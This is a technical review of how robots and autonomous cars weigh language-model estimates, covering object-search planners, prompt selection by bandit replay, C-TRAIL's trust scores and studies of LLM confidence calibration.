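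A power of 1 changes nothing and a power of 0 makes all the rooms equal. This is the same as multiplying every letter's score by a before the softmax. The other formula mixes the model's answer with a uniform distribution over the n rooms, where u is the uniform share:

discounted probability = (1 − u) × original probability + u ÷ n

The table shows both adjustments applied to an answer that gives the kitchen 99%, the garage 1% and the other rooms zero. The power is 0.5, the uniform share is 20%, and the failed look is the same as before, with 0.9 visibility.

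| Room | Original prior | After a failed look | Power of 0.5 | After a failed look | 20% uniform | After a failed look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 99% | 92% | 91% | 52% | 84% | 37% |
| Garage | 1% | 8% | 9% | 48% | 6% | 23% |
| Living room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |
| Bathroom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% | 20% |

Only the mixture protects against a false zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If the toaster is in the bathroom and the model gave that room zero probability, a robot using the power discount will go back and forth between the kitchen and the garage. The mixture also limits confidence. With four rooms and a 20% uniform share, no room's prior can exceed 85%, even if the model gives that room 100%.

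The power suits a model whose probabilities are often too extreme but still informative about the less likely rooms, because it brings all the ratios closer together, while the mixture suits a model that is usually right but occasionally gives a useless answer. Neither changes the ranking of the rooms, so the robot still tries the kitchen first if every room takes the same effort to search. However, the discount makes it give up on the kitchen sooner, so it may leave too early when the model was right and the camera missed the toaster.

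Both formulas resemble methods that statisticians use for old data that may not fit a new case, called power priors and robust mixtures. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested ways to limit the harm from a language model's priors, though in a setting far from robotics. They asked models how strongly each named feature affects an outcome, such as the sale price of a house, and used the answers as priors for regressions with as few as 20 examples. In one test they made the true effects random, so the model's answers were bound to be poor. Using the model's prior unchanged raised the prediction error (measured as log-loss) by 0.095 compared with a weak prior centred on zero. Letting the data set the width of the prior cut this excess error to 0.023, and mixing in the weak prior halved the remainder. The fourfold reduction from 0.095 to 0.023 depends on the weak prior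 they chose for comparison and disappears with a wider one.

The mixture was also safer than an all-or-nothing choice. In 40 further tests on outside data, its error was at most 7.5% above that of the better option, while the error of a rule that either trusted the model's prior or discarded it was up to 13.9% above. Most of these results come from one small model, so they support mixing in general better than they support any particular uniform share for a robot.

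Asking the model again is a poor substitute for discounting its answer. Zou and Liu found correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between errors across repeated answers, reworded questions and models from two companies. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than taking one. Treating the answers as independent evidence would make a robot overconfident. If it multiplied two identical answers of 85%, 7%, 5% and 3% and rescaled the products, the kitchen's probability would rise from 85% to 99% with no new information, and the robot would need another failed look to undo the increase.

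### Results in simulated homes and a small apartment

Kim and colleagues tested the system in simulated homes. To make the contents realistic, they used Housekeep, a dataset in which ten people ranked where they would put each object in each room, and turned the rankings into probabilities for placing objects. They built six layouts, ranging from four rooms with eight surfaces to eight rooms with 32 surfaces, and sampled 50 homes for each. A typical task was to find an apple and move it to the kitchen table, with obstacles blocking some of the views.

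The CoCo-TAMP paper compares six variants. One started from a uniform prior and another from the language model's prior, and both updated only on sightings of the target. Two more also used the similarity between objects. In the last two, the language model did the updating. The table shows how many seconds longer each variant took, on average, than the fastest one in the same layout.

| Variant | 4 rooms, 8 surfaces | 4 rooms, 16 surfaces | 6 rooms, 12 surfaces | 6 rooms, 24 surfaces | 8 rooms, 16 surfaces | 8 rooms, 32 surfaces |
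|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 633 | 715 | 1,205 | 1,994 | 1,565 | 3,018 |
| Model's prior | 99 | 170 | 248 | 1,213 | 134 | 1,925 |
| Uniform prior and similarity | 121 | 70 | 185 | 355 | 399 | 0 |
| Model's prior and similarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Uniform prior, model updates | 164 | 606 | 895 | 509 | 787 | 1,067 |
| Model's prior, model updates | 0.2 | 339 | 101 | 351 | 289 | 409 |

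The full system, which uses both the model's prior and similarity, cut planning and execution time by an average of 62.7% compared with the uniform prior alone. The model's prior helped by itself in every layout, but similarity helped much more in the two homes with the most surfaces per layout size, 24 and 32. Adding the prior to similarity made a clear difference in only three of the six layouts. In the other three, the 95% confidence intervals are consistent with no gain.

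The design of the homes also favours the prior, because objects were placed according to people's opinions about where they usually go, and a language model learns from text by people with much the same opinions. The 62.7% saving therefore applies to homes where common sense is right on average. It could be smaller in an untidy household or one with unusual habits.

The physical test used a Toyota robot in a mock apartment with two rooms and three surfaces. An apple lay on the kitchen table behind a cracker box and a cereal box, with a banana nearby. The robot took 365 seconds starting from a uniform prior, 112 seconds with similarity, and 100 seconds with both similarity and the model's prior, which was 72.6% less than with the uniform prior.

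With the uniform prior, the robot checked the coffee table, then the kitchen table, where the boxes hid the apple, then the bench, then the coffee table again, and found the apple on its fifth look. With similarity, it saw the banana on its second look and stayed to view the table from another angle. When it also used the model's prior, it went straight to the kitchen table, which saved one more look. Similarity accounted for 253 of the 265 seconds saved, and the prior for only 12. Kim and colleagues report a single time for each method, in an apartment with three places to search, so the percentage is best read as a demonstration.

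### When the objects are in the wrong places

Kim and colleagues also placed the objects at random in five homes, each with six rooms and 12 surfaces. All the variants with Bayesian updates completed the tasks. When the model updated the beliefs itself, the robot exceeded the limit of 100 replans in three of the five trials.

In that variant, the prompt contains the current belief, the place the robot has just searched, how much of it was visible, whether the robot found the object there and what else it saw. The model then answers another multiple-choice question, and the probabilities it gives the answer letters become the new belief. This procedure doesn't ensure that a failed search lowers the belief in the place searched. A model could keep giving the kitchen 99% because toasters are usually in kitchens, whereas Bayes' rule would divide the kitchen's odds by nine after each failed search.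 This is a plausible cause of the failures, although the trials don't isolate it.

The Bayesian variants succeeded in all five homes, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A method that fails 30% of the time would still succeed in all five about 17% of the time. Random placement is also a milder test than a home that consistently contradicts the model, since chance puts some objects where the model expects them.

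The results from the ordinary homes are weaker evidence against letting the model do the updating than Kim and colleagues suggest. In their table, updating by the model was faster than Bayesian updating from a uniform prior in all six layouts, although their text says it took longer. It was slower in all six than Bayesian updating with similarity, which is the fairer comparison because both methods use the other objects in view. The failures in the rearranged homes are therefore the better reason to leave the updating to Bayes' rule.

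### The filter forgets who was wrong

If the robot finds the toaster in the garage, its belief about the toaster becomes correct, but CoCo-TAMP does not record that the model gave the garage a probability of only 7%. When somebody asks for the kettle the next day, CoCo-TAMP again uses the model's answer without discounting it, however many times the robot has had to correct the model.

*Interleaved POMDP Planning for Multi-Object Search in Unknown Multi-Room Household Environments* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with a partial form of memory. The planner updates one belief from observations and derives a second from it using relations the language model supplies, so the first belief keeps the observations even if the relations turn out to be bad. It also stores habits of the particular home, such as a user always leaving a coffee cup on the study table. A stored habit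 can correct the model's answer about the cup, but it doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. The experiments don't test the model's contribution separately from the rest of the planner.

Measuring the model's reliability would take little extra work, because a search robot already receives the prior at the start and usually learns the object's true location at the end. These supply the original answers and the reference that Samani and Atkeson call for. Suppose that in homes with four rooms the model always gives its top-ranked room 99% and splits the rest evenly, and that this room is correct for 16 of 20 objects. To bring 99% down to 80%, the designer could mix in a uniform distribution with a weight of about 26%, or raise the probabilities to a power of about 0.44 and renormalise them. With enough searches, the same kind of record could also show which model or prompt gives better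 answers. *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) makes that choice part of the planner. The log needs to include abandoned searches, because the robot most often fails to find objects in unlikely places, and omitting those failures would make the model look more reliable than it is.

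## A household search planner combines the model's probabilities with travel costs

A robot can use a language model to estimate where a wallet is likely to be, but the best place to look first also depends on how far away each place is. In *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection*, Paudel, Khanal and colleagues use a language model to estimate the chance that each container holds the object, a map to get the distances, and a planner to find the search order with the lowest expected cost. A container can be any place where an object might be, including a bed or table.

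### From probabilities to a search order

The robot knows the rooms and the containers but not what the containers hold. For each container, the software asks the model to write down the probability P of finding the object there. The planner puts these numbers into a Bellman equation, which defines the cost of an action partly by the cost of whatever follows it:

expected cost of searching a container next = distance to it + cost of searching it + (1 − P) × expected cost of continuing from there

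The last term includes 1 − P because the robot continues only if the object isn't in that container.

Suppose the robot has to find an apple. The fridge is 10 m away and has a probability of 0.7, the counter is 3 m away and has a probability of 0.3, and the two are 9 m apart. If searching itself costs nothing, the two possible orders cost:

counter first: 3 + 0.7 × 9 = 9.3 m

fridge first: 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 12.7 m

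The robot should try the counter first, although the apple is more likely to be in the fridge. Stopping at the counter adds only 2 m to the trip to the fridge, and three times out of ten it makes the rest of the trip unnecessary.

There are 40,320 possible orders for searching eight containers and about 479 million for twelve, so the planner considers at most eight containers at a time. It prioritises those with high probabilities and short distances, and adds others as the robot crosses containers off. If the model gives a container too low a probability, the robot may search it late, but will still get to it. The robot must recognise the object the first time it searches the right container, because the planner never sends it back. CoCo-TAMP, by contrast, allows for missed detections and can send the robot back.

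The probabilities don't have to add up to 1. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues treat each one as a separate estimate, since a home can contain several apples or none. This assumption is less suitable for an object like a person's only wallet. Suppose the wallet must be in one of three places, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the robot searches them in that order, it has a 20% chance of needing to visit the third. The planner instead multiplies the chances of not finding the wallet in the first two places, 0.5 and 0.7, and gets 35%, so it overestimates the expected travel.

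### How wrong the probability can be before the order changes

Suppose there is exactly one apple, which is in the fridge with probability p and on the counter with probability 1 − p. The expected travel is 3 + 9p if the robot searches the counter first and 10 + 9(1 − p), or 19 − 9p, if it searches the fridge first. These are equal when p is 16/18, or about 0.89. The robot goes to the counter first whenever p is lower, so an estimate of 0.7 when the correct figure is 0.4 is a large error that doesn't change the route.

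| True probability of the fridge | Counter first | Fridge first | Loss from the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.6 m | 15.4 m | 8.8 m |
| 70% | 9.3 m | 12.7 m | 3.4 m |
| 90% | 11.1 m | 10.9 m | 0.2 m |
| 100% | 12.0 m | 10.0 m | 2.0 m |

Overestimating the probability that the apple is in the fridge can lengthen the search much more than underestimating it. If the model gives 95% when the correct figure is 40%, the robot goes to the fridge first and the average search is 8.8 m longer. If the model gives 70% when the apple is always in the fridge, the average search is only 2 m longer. Errors in either direction close to the threshold add very little distance, because the two search orders have almost the same average length there.

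With other distances the threshold moves:

threshold = 1/2 + (extra distance to the farther place ÷ twice the distance between the places)

If the fridge were 4 m away, the counter 3 m away and the two 5 m apart, the threshold for searching the fridge first would be a probability of 0.6. If the model gave 0.7 when the correct figure was 0.5, the search order would change, but this would add only 1 m to the average distance travelled.

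A more accurate probability is therefore worth obtaining only if it could change the decision and the expected saving outweighs the effort of obtaining it. Suppose the designer thinks the true probability for the fridge in the first example is equally likely to be 50%, 70% or 90%. Knowing which is correct would change the search order only in the 90% case, where it would save 0.2 m. The average saving is about 7 cm, so almost any extra query that delays the robot is a waste. Asking a person who knows where the apple is would save more, reducing the average distance travelled by 1.4 m, from 9.3 m to 7.9 m.

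Because Paudel, Khanal and colleagues' planner takes each probability separately, some errors cancel. With these distances, it goes to the fridge first only if the fridge's probability exceeds the counter's by more than 7/9, or about 0.78. If the model overstates both probabilities by the same amount, the order stays the same. If it leaves the counter at 0.3, even a probability of 1 for the fridge can't change the order. A poorly calibrated model can therefore produce good routes, and its calibration alone doesn't show how much travel its errors will add.

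### Trying out prompts and models

The designer may not know which combination of prompt and model suits a given home, and the robot can find out only by searching for things. Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot has to balance exploration (trying combinations it knows little about) against exploitation (using the one that has done best so far).

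A common solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, the basis of the UCT formula for the car behind the truck. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (Kuleshov and Precup, 2014) traces the idea to Lai and Robbins in 1985 and a simpler version to Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer in 2002. Kocsis and Szepesvári extended it to tree search in 2006. Since the robot wants low distances rather than high rewards, the rule here subtracts the square-root term, which encourages exploration, and the robot uses the combination with the lowest score:

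score = average distance so far − c × √(ln k ÷ n)

Here k is the number of searches so far, n is the number that used this combination, and c is again the designer's constant.

The rule learns slowly when the options are similar. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the standard proof, in which reliably telling a worse option from the best one takes 6 × ln T ÷ Δ² trials of the worse option. T is the total number of rounds, and Δ is the difference between the two options' average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. For 100 rounds and a difference of 0.1, that is more than 2,700 trials. The rule usually does better than its proof guarantees, but a household robot would still have to make many poor searches to learn which of two reasonable prompts is better.

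### Replaying a search with a different prompt

Ordinary bandit algorithms get feedback only on the option they choose. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) contrasts this with full feedback, where the outcome of every option is revealed after each round. For example, an investor who buys one stock can still look up how the others performed. Object search comes close to full feedback because the robot has the object's location after each successful search, and its map contains the distances of the routes it didn't take.

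After each search, offline replay uses this information to work out the route that every other combination of prompt and model would have produced, and adds up the distances until that route reaches the container where the robot found the object. If the robot checked the counter and then found the apple in the fridge, it travelled 12 m. A prompt that favoured the fridge strongly enough would have sent it there first, and it would have travelled only 10 m. With only these two places the comparison is exact, because the robot has already seen that the apple was not on the counter.

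The selection rule then becomes:

score = the larger of (average replayed distance) and (average distance so far − c × √(ln k ÷ n))

The invented figures below show the effect after 20 searches, with c set to 10.

| Combination | Searches | Average distance | Score without replay | Average replayed distance | Score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 22 m | 17.0 | 21 m | 21 |
| B | 6 | 24 m | 16.9 | 23 m | 23 |
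| C | 2 | 28 m | 15.8 | 27 m | 27 |

Without replay, the robot next tries C, because two searches are too few to rule it out. Replay gives it evidence about C from the other searches too, so it uses A instead. Each replay takes less than a couple of seconds, partly because the software stores the model's earlier answers.

This is a coarser control than the discounts a designer could apply to CoCo-TAMP's prior, because the planner uses the selected model's probabilities unchanged. However, the robot can stop using a combination that performs badly. In the simulated tests, one option was to go to the nearest unsearched container without consulting a language model, so the robot could learn to ignore the models if they all did badly.

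### The bias in replay

Replay requires an assumption about what was in the containers that the robot didn't open. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues assume that none of them held the object. They call this assumption pessimistic and acknowledge that the resulting costs may be somewhat biased.

Suppose one prompt sends the robot straight to the fridge, where it finds an apple after 10 m. Another prompt would have sent it to the counter first. Replay assigns that prompt 3 + 9 = 12 m, the distance to the fridge via the counter. But if there was a second apple on the counter, the robot would have found it after 3 m, so the second prompt was 7 m better than the first, not 2 m worse. This error always favours the prompts the robot already uses, because an undiscovered copy of the object can only shorten the alternative route.

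The bias can also last. Under the ordinary rule, the exploration term of a neglected combination keeps growing with ln k, so the robot eventually tries it again. But the replay rule keeps the score from falling below the average replayed distance, however long the combination goes unused. If replay consistently overstates the distance for the best prompt, the robot may never return to that prompt. A designer could guard against this by occasionally running a prompt with a poor replay score and comparing the real distance with the replayed one.

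*Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction* (Paudel and Stein, 2023) gives a reason to accept some bias. It introduced replay for robots travelling to a destination through unfamiliar buildings. In a cautious version, Paudel and Stein assumed that any unseen area might contain a shortcut. This gave a true lower limit on the travel each alternative would have required, which preserved the bandit rule's guarantee of finding the best option in the long run. In a bolder version, they assumed that unseen areas contained no shortcuts, which was false in their simulated offices. They measured regret, the total extra travel compared with using the best option from the start. After 100 trips in one office setting, the cautious version had reduced regret by 14% compared with the ordinary rule, and the bolder version by 96%. The bolder version may be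 a reasonable choice for a robot that makes only 100 trips, but there is more reason to keep the guarantee if the robot will stay in the same home for years.

### Tests in 150 simulated homes

Paudel, Khanal and colleagues tested the planner in 150 homes from the ProcTHOR simulator. They compared it with a language model that chose the next container directly and with a robot that always searched the nearest unsearched container. They tried three prompts for the planner. Two included a description of the home and an example, and a minimal one contained only the question. The table shows the average distance travelled, in the simulation's units. The nearest-first robot averaged 354.

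| Language model | Planner, best prompt | Planner, worst prompt | Model chooses directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 242 | 264 | 275 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 216 | 266 | 233 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 217 | 221 | 284 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 281 | 313 | 806 |

The planner improved on direct choice by up to 11.8%, from 275 to 242 with GPT-5 Mini, and on nearest-first search by up to 39.2%, from 354 to 216 with Gemini. Both figures use the planner's best of three prompts, whereas direct choice had only one prompt. With Gemini and the minimal prompt, the planner travelled 14% farther than direct choice. Gemini choosing directly also did better than GPT-5 Mini with the planner, so in this test the choice of model mattered about as much as the planning.

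The planner also had better information in this comparison. The prompt for direct choice listed the distances between rooms, while the planner had the distance to every container. Some of the planner's advantage may therefore come from more detailed distance data rather than from the Bellman equation.

Llama's results make a stronger case for using the model only to estimate probabilities and leaving the decision to the planner. When this small model chose directly, the robot travelled more than twice as far as the nearest-first robot. When the same model only supplied probabilities, the robot travelled 12% to 21% less than nearest-first. A plausible explanation is that a short distance can outweigh a bad probability in the planner, whereas nothing corrects a bad choice before the robot follows it.

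The simulated homes are more predictable than many real ones. *ProcTHOR* (Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the simulator fills them. For each piece of furniture, it draws objects at random based on how often each kind appeared on that kind of furniture in hand-modelled rooms, with some adjustments. As in CoCo-TAMP's simulated homes, most objects are in conventional places, which helps the language model. Because the simulator draws separately for each piece of furniture, a home can contain several objects of the same kind. This fits the planner's separate probabilities well, but it also creates the hidden copies that can cause errors in replay.

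A small neural network can also supply the probabilities. Arnob, Merlin and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Task Planning with Missing Objects using Learning-Informed Object Search*, used nearly the same equation with a network trained on 500 ProcTHOR homes. Over 200 trials, their robot's costs were 59.9% lower than those of nearest-first search. This figure isn't comparable with the 39.2% above, because their robot also had to pick the object up and carry it back to the start. The team also passed the expected cost of each search to a task planner, which could then decide which objects to look for and when. Their network was trained on homes from the same simulator it was tested in, an advantage that a robot in a real home would lack.

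### Tests of prompt selection and the physical robot

In the simulated prompt-selection tests, the robot chose among nine strategies. Six paired the planner's three prompts with GPT-5 Mini or Gemini, two let one of those models choose directly, and the last was nearest-first search. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues simulated 500 sequences of 100 searches each. By the end of a sequence, replay had lowered the average distance by 6.5% and regret by 33.8% compared with the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule. The percentage is larger for regret because regret excludes the distance that even the best strategy must travel. The 500 sequences reshuffle the same 150 homes, so they test sensitivity to search order more than performance in new homes.

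The physical trials used a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot in an apartment with four rooms and nine containers. The robot searched for five objects, with GPT-5 as the language model.

| Object | Planner, minimal prompt | Model chooses directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket | 23.2 m | 23.7 m |
| Mobile phone | 24.7 m | 33.6 m |
| Remote control | 7.6 m | 14.3 m |
| Pillow | 6.8 m | 6.8 m |
| Wallet | 13.2 m | 27.9 m |
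| Average | 15.1 m | 21.3 m |

The planner travelled 29% less on average, and nearly half the saving came from the search for the wallet. It did at least as well for every object, but five searches in one apartment can't show how large the advantage would be elsewhere. The minimal prompt did as well here as a prompt with a full description of the home, although it had done worst with both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini in simulation.

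Replay also did better than the ordinary rule in the apartment, averaging 15.2 m against 17.0 m over five searches with three strategies. Paudel, Khanal and colleagues report regrets of 21.6 m and 33.0 m for these searches, but those figures don't match the averages. The best strategy's figure was 15.1 m, so five searches averaging 15.2 m should give a regret of about half a metre. The simulated regrets at 50 searches are also larger than the average distances imply, so the 6.5% reduction in distance is safer evidence for replay than the 33.8% reduction in regret.

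## C-TRAIL scores the relations a model reports about traffic

A car has to decide how far to follow a model's answer before it sees what happens, whereas a search robot can usually judge the model's estimates afterwards, once it finds out where the object was. *C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving planner that computes a trust score for each new set of answers. The score depends on whether repeated answers agree and whether the suggested action is physically plausible. The planner uses the score to set how strongly the model's suggestions steer a Monte Carlo tree search.

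### What goes into the prompt

At each planning step, the software writes the positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and neighbouring vehicles into a prompt. The published example has three vehicles on a four-lane highway.

| Vehicle | Position along the road | Position across the road | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRAIL's car | 408.13 m | 0.00 m | 24.03 m/s |
| Vehicle 992 | 422.72 m | 4.00 m | 17.25 m/s |
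| Vehicle 712 | 442.23 m | 0.00 m | 22.84 m/s |

For each neighbour, the model has to choose one of eight relations: ahead, behind, left, right, left ahead, right ahead, left behind or right behind. It also has to choose one of five actions for the car, which are to carry on, speed up, slow down, turn left or turn right. In the reply that Cui and colleagues present as correct, vehicle 992 is right ahead, vehicle 712 is ahead, and the action is to turn left. (The car is in lane 1 at a sideways position of zero, with vehicle 992's lane to its right, so it may already be in the leftmost lane. If so, even this reply contains an impossible action.)

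C-TRAIL sends the prompt five times, using a setting that allows some randomness in the replies. The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

### The agreement score

For each neighbouring vehicle, C-TRAIL counts how often each relation appears in the five replies and computes:

agreement score = share of the most common relation − 0.3 × entropy

entropy = −(sum of share × ln(share) over all the relations that appear)

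Entropy is zero when all the replies coincide and grows as they spread over more relations.

| Replies | Largest share | Entropy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five the same | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Four to one | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Three, one and one | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 − 0.29 = 0.31 |

If all five replies differ, the score is −0.28. Five replies can split in only seven ways, so the score is a coarse measure.

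Suppose a van is behind the car in the left lane, but all five replies place it ahead on the left. The largest share is 1 and the entropy is 0, so the score is 1.0. Five correct replies would get the same score because the formula uses only the replies.

How much to trust a unanimous answer depends on whether the model's mistakes are random or repeated. Suppose the model reports the right relation 63.4% of the time, the average that Cui and colleagues measured before any filtering. If each mistake were a random draw from the seven wrong relations, five replies would almost never agree on the same wrong one, and only about one in 37,000 unanimous answers would be wrong. If the model instead made the same mistake every time for 12% of vehicles, and its other mistakes were random, 41% of its unanimous answers would be wrong, even with the same overall accuracy.

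C-TRAIL then averages the agreement scores over all the neighbouring vehicles. If three distant cars score 1.0 and the van beside the autonomous car scores 0.31, the average stays high at 0.83 despite the doubt about the most important vehicle. However, C-TRAIL still weights each relation by its own score when it encodes the scene for the planner.

### The physical check and the gate

The physical check compares the state that should follow the suggested action with an observed state. It gives a quarter of the weight to each of four terms:

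physical score = ¼ × [(1 − speed difference ÷ 40) + e^(−0.5 × acceleration difference) + cos(heading difference) + lane term]

The speed difference is in metres per second, and the lane term is 1 if the lanes are consistent and 0 if they aren't. A gate then joins this score to the average agreement score:

trust score = average agreement score × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−κ × (physical score − η)))

The second factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It equals one half when the physical score is at the threshold η, and κ sets how steeply it rises around that point. Cui and colleagues give no value for κ or η, so the examples below use illustrative values of κ = 10 and η = 0.5, with an agreement score of 0.65.

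| Speed difference | Acceleration difference | Heading difference | Lanes consistent | Physical score | Gate | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 5° | Yes | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 2 m/s | 1 m/s² | 5° | No | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 10 m/s | 3 m/s² | 30° | No | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The trust score depends on the missing constants. With κ at 5 and η at 0.8, the score in the top row would be 0.40 instead of 0.64.

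The check also penalizes some large errors only slightly. A 30° heading error lowers the physical score by only 0.03, although a car travelling at 24 m/s at that angle would cross a four-metre lane in a third of a second.

### What the car can know before it acts

Cui and colleagues describe each difference as the gap between the predicted next state and the "actual observed state", which is ambiguous. If it means the state after the action, the car can't know the difference in speed, acceleration or heading before it acts. It could then use the check only for its next decision, by which time the model has suggested something else.

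If it means the present state, the car can compute every term before acting, but the check gives higher scores to actions that change little. Carrying on at the same speed in the same lane scores a perfect 1.0. An emergency stop that takes 8 m/s off the speed in one second scores about 0.70, even if it is the only way to avoid a crash. A lane change could score zero on the lane term.

A more useful check in advance would compare the action with fixed limits that are known before the car moves, such as how hard it can brake and whether there is a lane to turn into.

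### No formula compares a relation with the road

Both readings leave a larger gap, because the physical check tests the suggested action, not the reported relations. If all five replies put the van in the wrong place and suggest slowing down gently, the agreement score is 1.0 and the physical score is high, so C-TRAIL gives the false relation nearly full trust. None of the paper's formulas compares a relation with the vehicles' actual positions. Cui and colleagues write that new observations let C-TRAIL reassess the relations, but the update recomputes the same two scores. Their released code could still include a comparison that the paper omits.

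The comparison would be easy to add, because a few lines of code would get every relation right if the positions were accurate. Subtracting the car's position from vehicle 992's gives 14.59 m forward and 4.00 m to the right, so vehicle 992 is ahead on the right. Vehicle 712 is 34.10 m forward and 0 m to the side, so it is ahead. The prompt also includes both relations in words, before the instruction to report them. To measure the model's accuracy, Cui and colleagues compared its answers with relations derived from the vehicles' motion, so their evaluation already contained the correct answers.

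That makes the model's raw accuracy of 63.4% surprisingly low. Some of the errors may be formatting mistakes. The incorrect replies that Cui and colleagues show include errors that ordinary software could catch: a missing label, two vehicle numbers in the wrong order, and a relation called "TopLeft", which isn't on the list.

Filtering with the physical check alone raised accuracy to 75.6%, and using both checks raised it to 86.1%. Since the physical check contains no information about relations, its 12-point gain probably comes from replies in which both the action and the relations were bad. The paper doesn't report what share of relations the filter removed, which matters because removing one can be dangerous. In one of the crashes the paper describes, the filter removed an approaching vehicle and the planner treated the lane as clear.

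Cui and colleagues also tested the score by replacing 40% of the relations with random wrong ones. Trust fell from 0.87 to 0.43 within six steps. An agreement score detects random errors best. If the test changed each reply separately, the agreement score for a vehicle on which all five replies had agreed would fall from 1.0 to about 0.36 on average. The score would have stayed at 1.0 if all five replies had been given the same wrong relation.

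C-TRAIL's figures suggest that repeated mistakes were common. In normal highway driving, the trust score settled at 0.89. The gate can't exceed 1, so the average agreement score must have been at least 0.89, meaning at least 89% of replies matched the most common answer for their vehicle. But only 68.4% of the raw relations on the highway were correct. If both figures describe similar driving, at least a fifth of all replies gave the most common answer and were wrong.

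A correct relation can also become outdated before the planner uses it. Language-model calls take about 13 seconds per step on the highway. C-TRAIL's car is gaining on vehicle 992 at 6.8 m/s, so if both kept their speeds, vehicle 992 would be about 76 m behind the car by the time the answer "right ahead" arrived. A simulator can pause until the reply arrives, but a real car would need to check the relation against current positions.

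### Relations that would need a language model

Cui and colleagues credit C-TRAIL with recognising when another vehicle is "closing rapidly". This relation isn't one of the eight listed. It would be more useful than most of them, but it also requires only arithmetic. Dividing the 14.59 m gap to vehicle 992 by the closing speed gives about two seconds until the car draws level.

A language model has more to add when a relation depends on what something means. Coordinates can show that a truck has stopped, but not whether it has broken down or is waiting for a gap. A ball rolling out between parked cars may mean that a child is about to follow, and a handwritten sign may mark a lane closure ahead. The model would need a camera image or a written description of these details to infer any of this, but C-TRAIL's prompt contains only motion data and lanes.

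Tests in *Trust-Guided Multimodal LLM Integration with Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* fit this distinction. Guidance from a language model improved results by 46% at pedestrian crossings but only 10% during highway cruising.

The relations for which a language model is most needed are also the hardest to check, because no formula gives the right answer. A designer may have little evidence of whether the model is right except its own signals of confidence.

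### How well agreement predicts correctness

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers to each question in every run. The questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The majority answer was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, but the link was weak. The rank correlation, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 in science and from 0.31 to 0.59 in mathematics. Two wrong answers rarely match by chance when there are a thousand possible answers, but C-TRAIL has only eight relations, which is closer to the four-option case.

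The largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the most consistent replies, but its majority answers were wrong more often than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini at the same level of agreement. GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of its science results, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of these. For GPT-4.1 mini, the error rate was 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and between 36% and 43% when it didn't. In C-TRAIL, 80% agreement is four replies out of five, which scores at least 0.65.

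The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates don't carry over to traffic, but the cause of the errors is more relevant. On 28% of the science questions, every participant who ran GPT-4.1 found at least 80% agreement but no more than 30% of the answers correct, so more samples would not have revealed these mistakes.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities

After the model answers, a system can also ask it how likely the answer is to be right. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared this signal with agreement and stated confidence on 99 trivia questions. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared it with stated confidence and option probabilities on robot tasks, in tests of CURE, which separates several causes of uncertainty.

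The trivia results below use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give 0.5. The other results are rank correlations, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Test | Measure | Agreement | Stated confidence | Asked afterwards | Probability of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.92 | – |
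| Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | AUROC | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.96 | – |
| Science, GPT-4.1 mini (Ding) | Correlation | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 | – |
| Kitchen robot (Yin and colleagues) | Correlation | – | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Tabletop robot (Yin and colleagues) | Correlation | – | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

No signal is best in every comparison. Stated confidence did much better than agreement on the trivia questions, but Meyer and colleagues took only three extra samples per question, and the two models made only nine and eight errors. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake in four of the nine errors and two of the eight. Ding's comparison covers 50 questions, and its margins of error are too wide to rank the signals. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which agreement was often better calibrated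 than stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Model size may explain part of the conflict. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A car or robot that runs a small model on board to save time may therefore get almost no information from the model's stated confidence.

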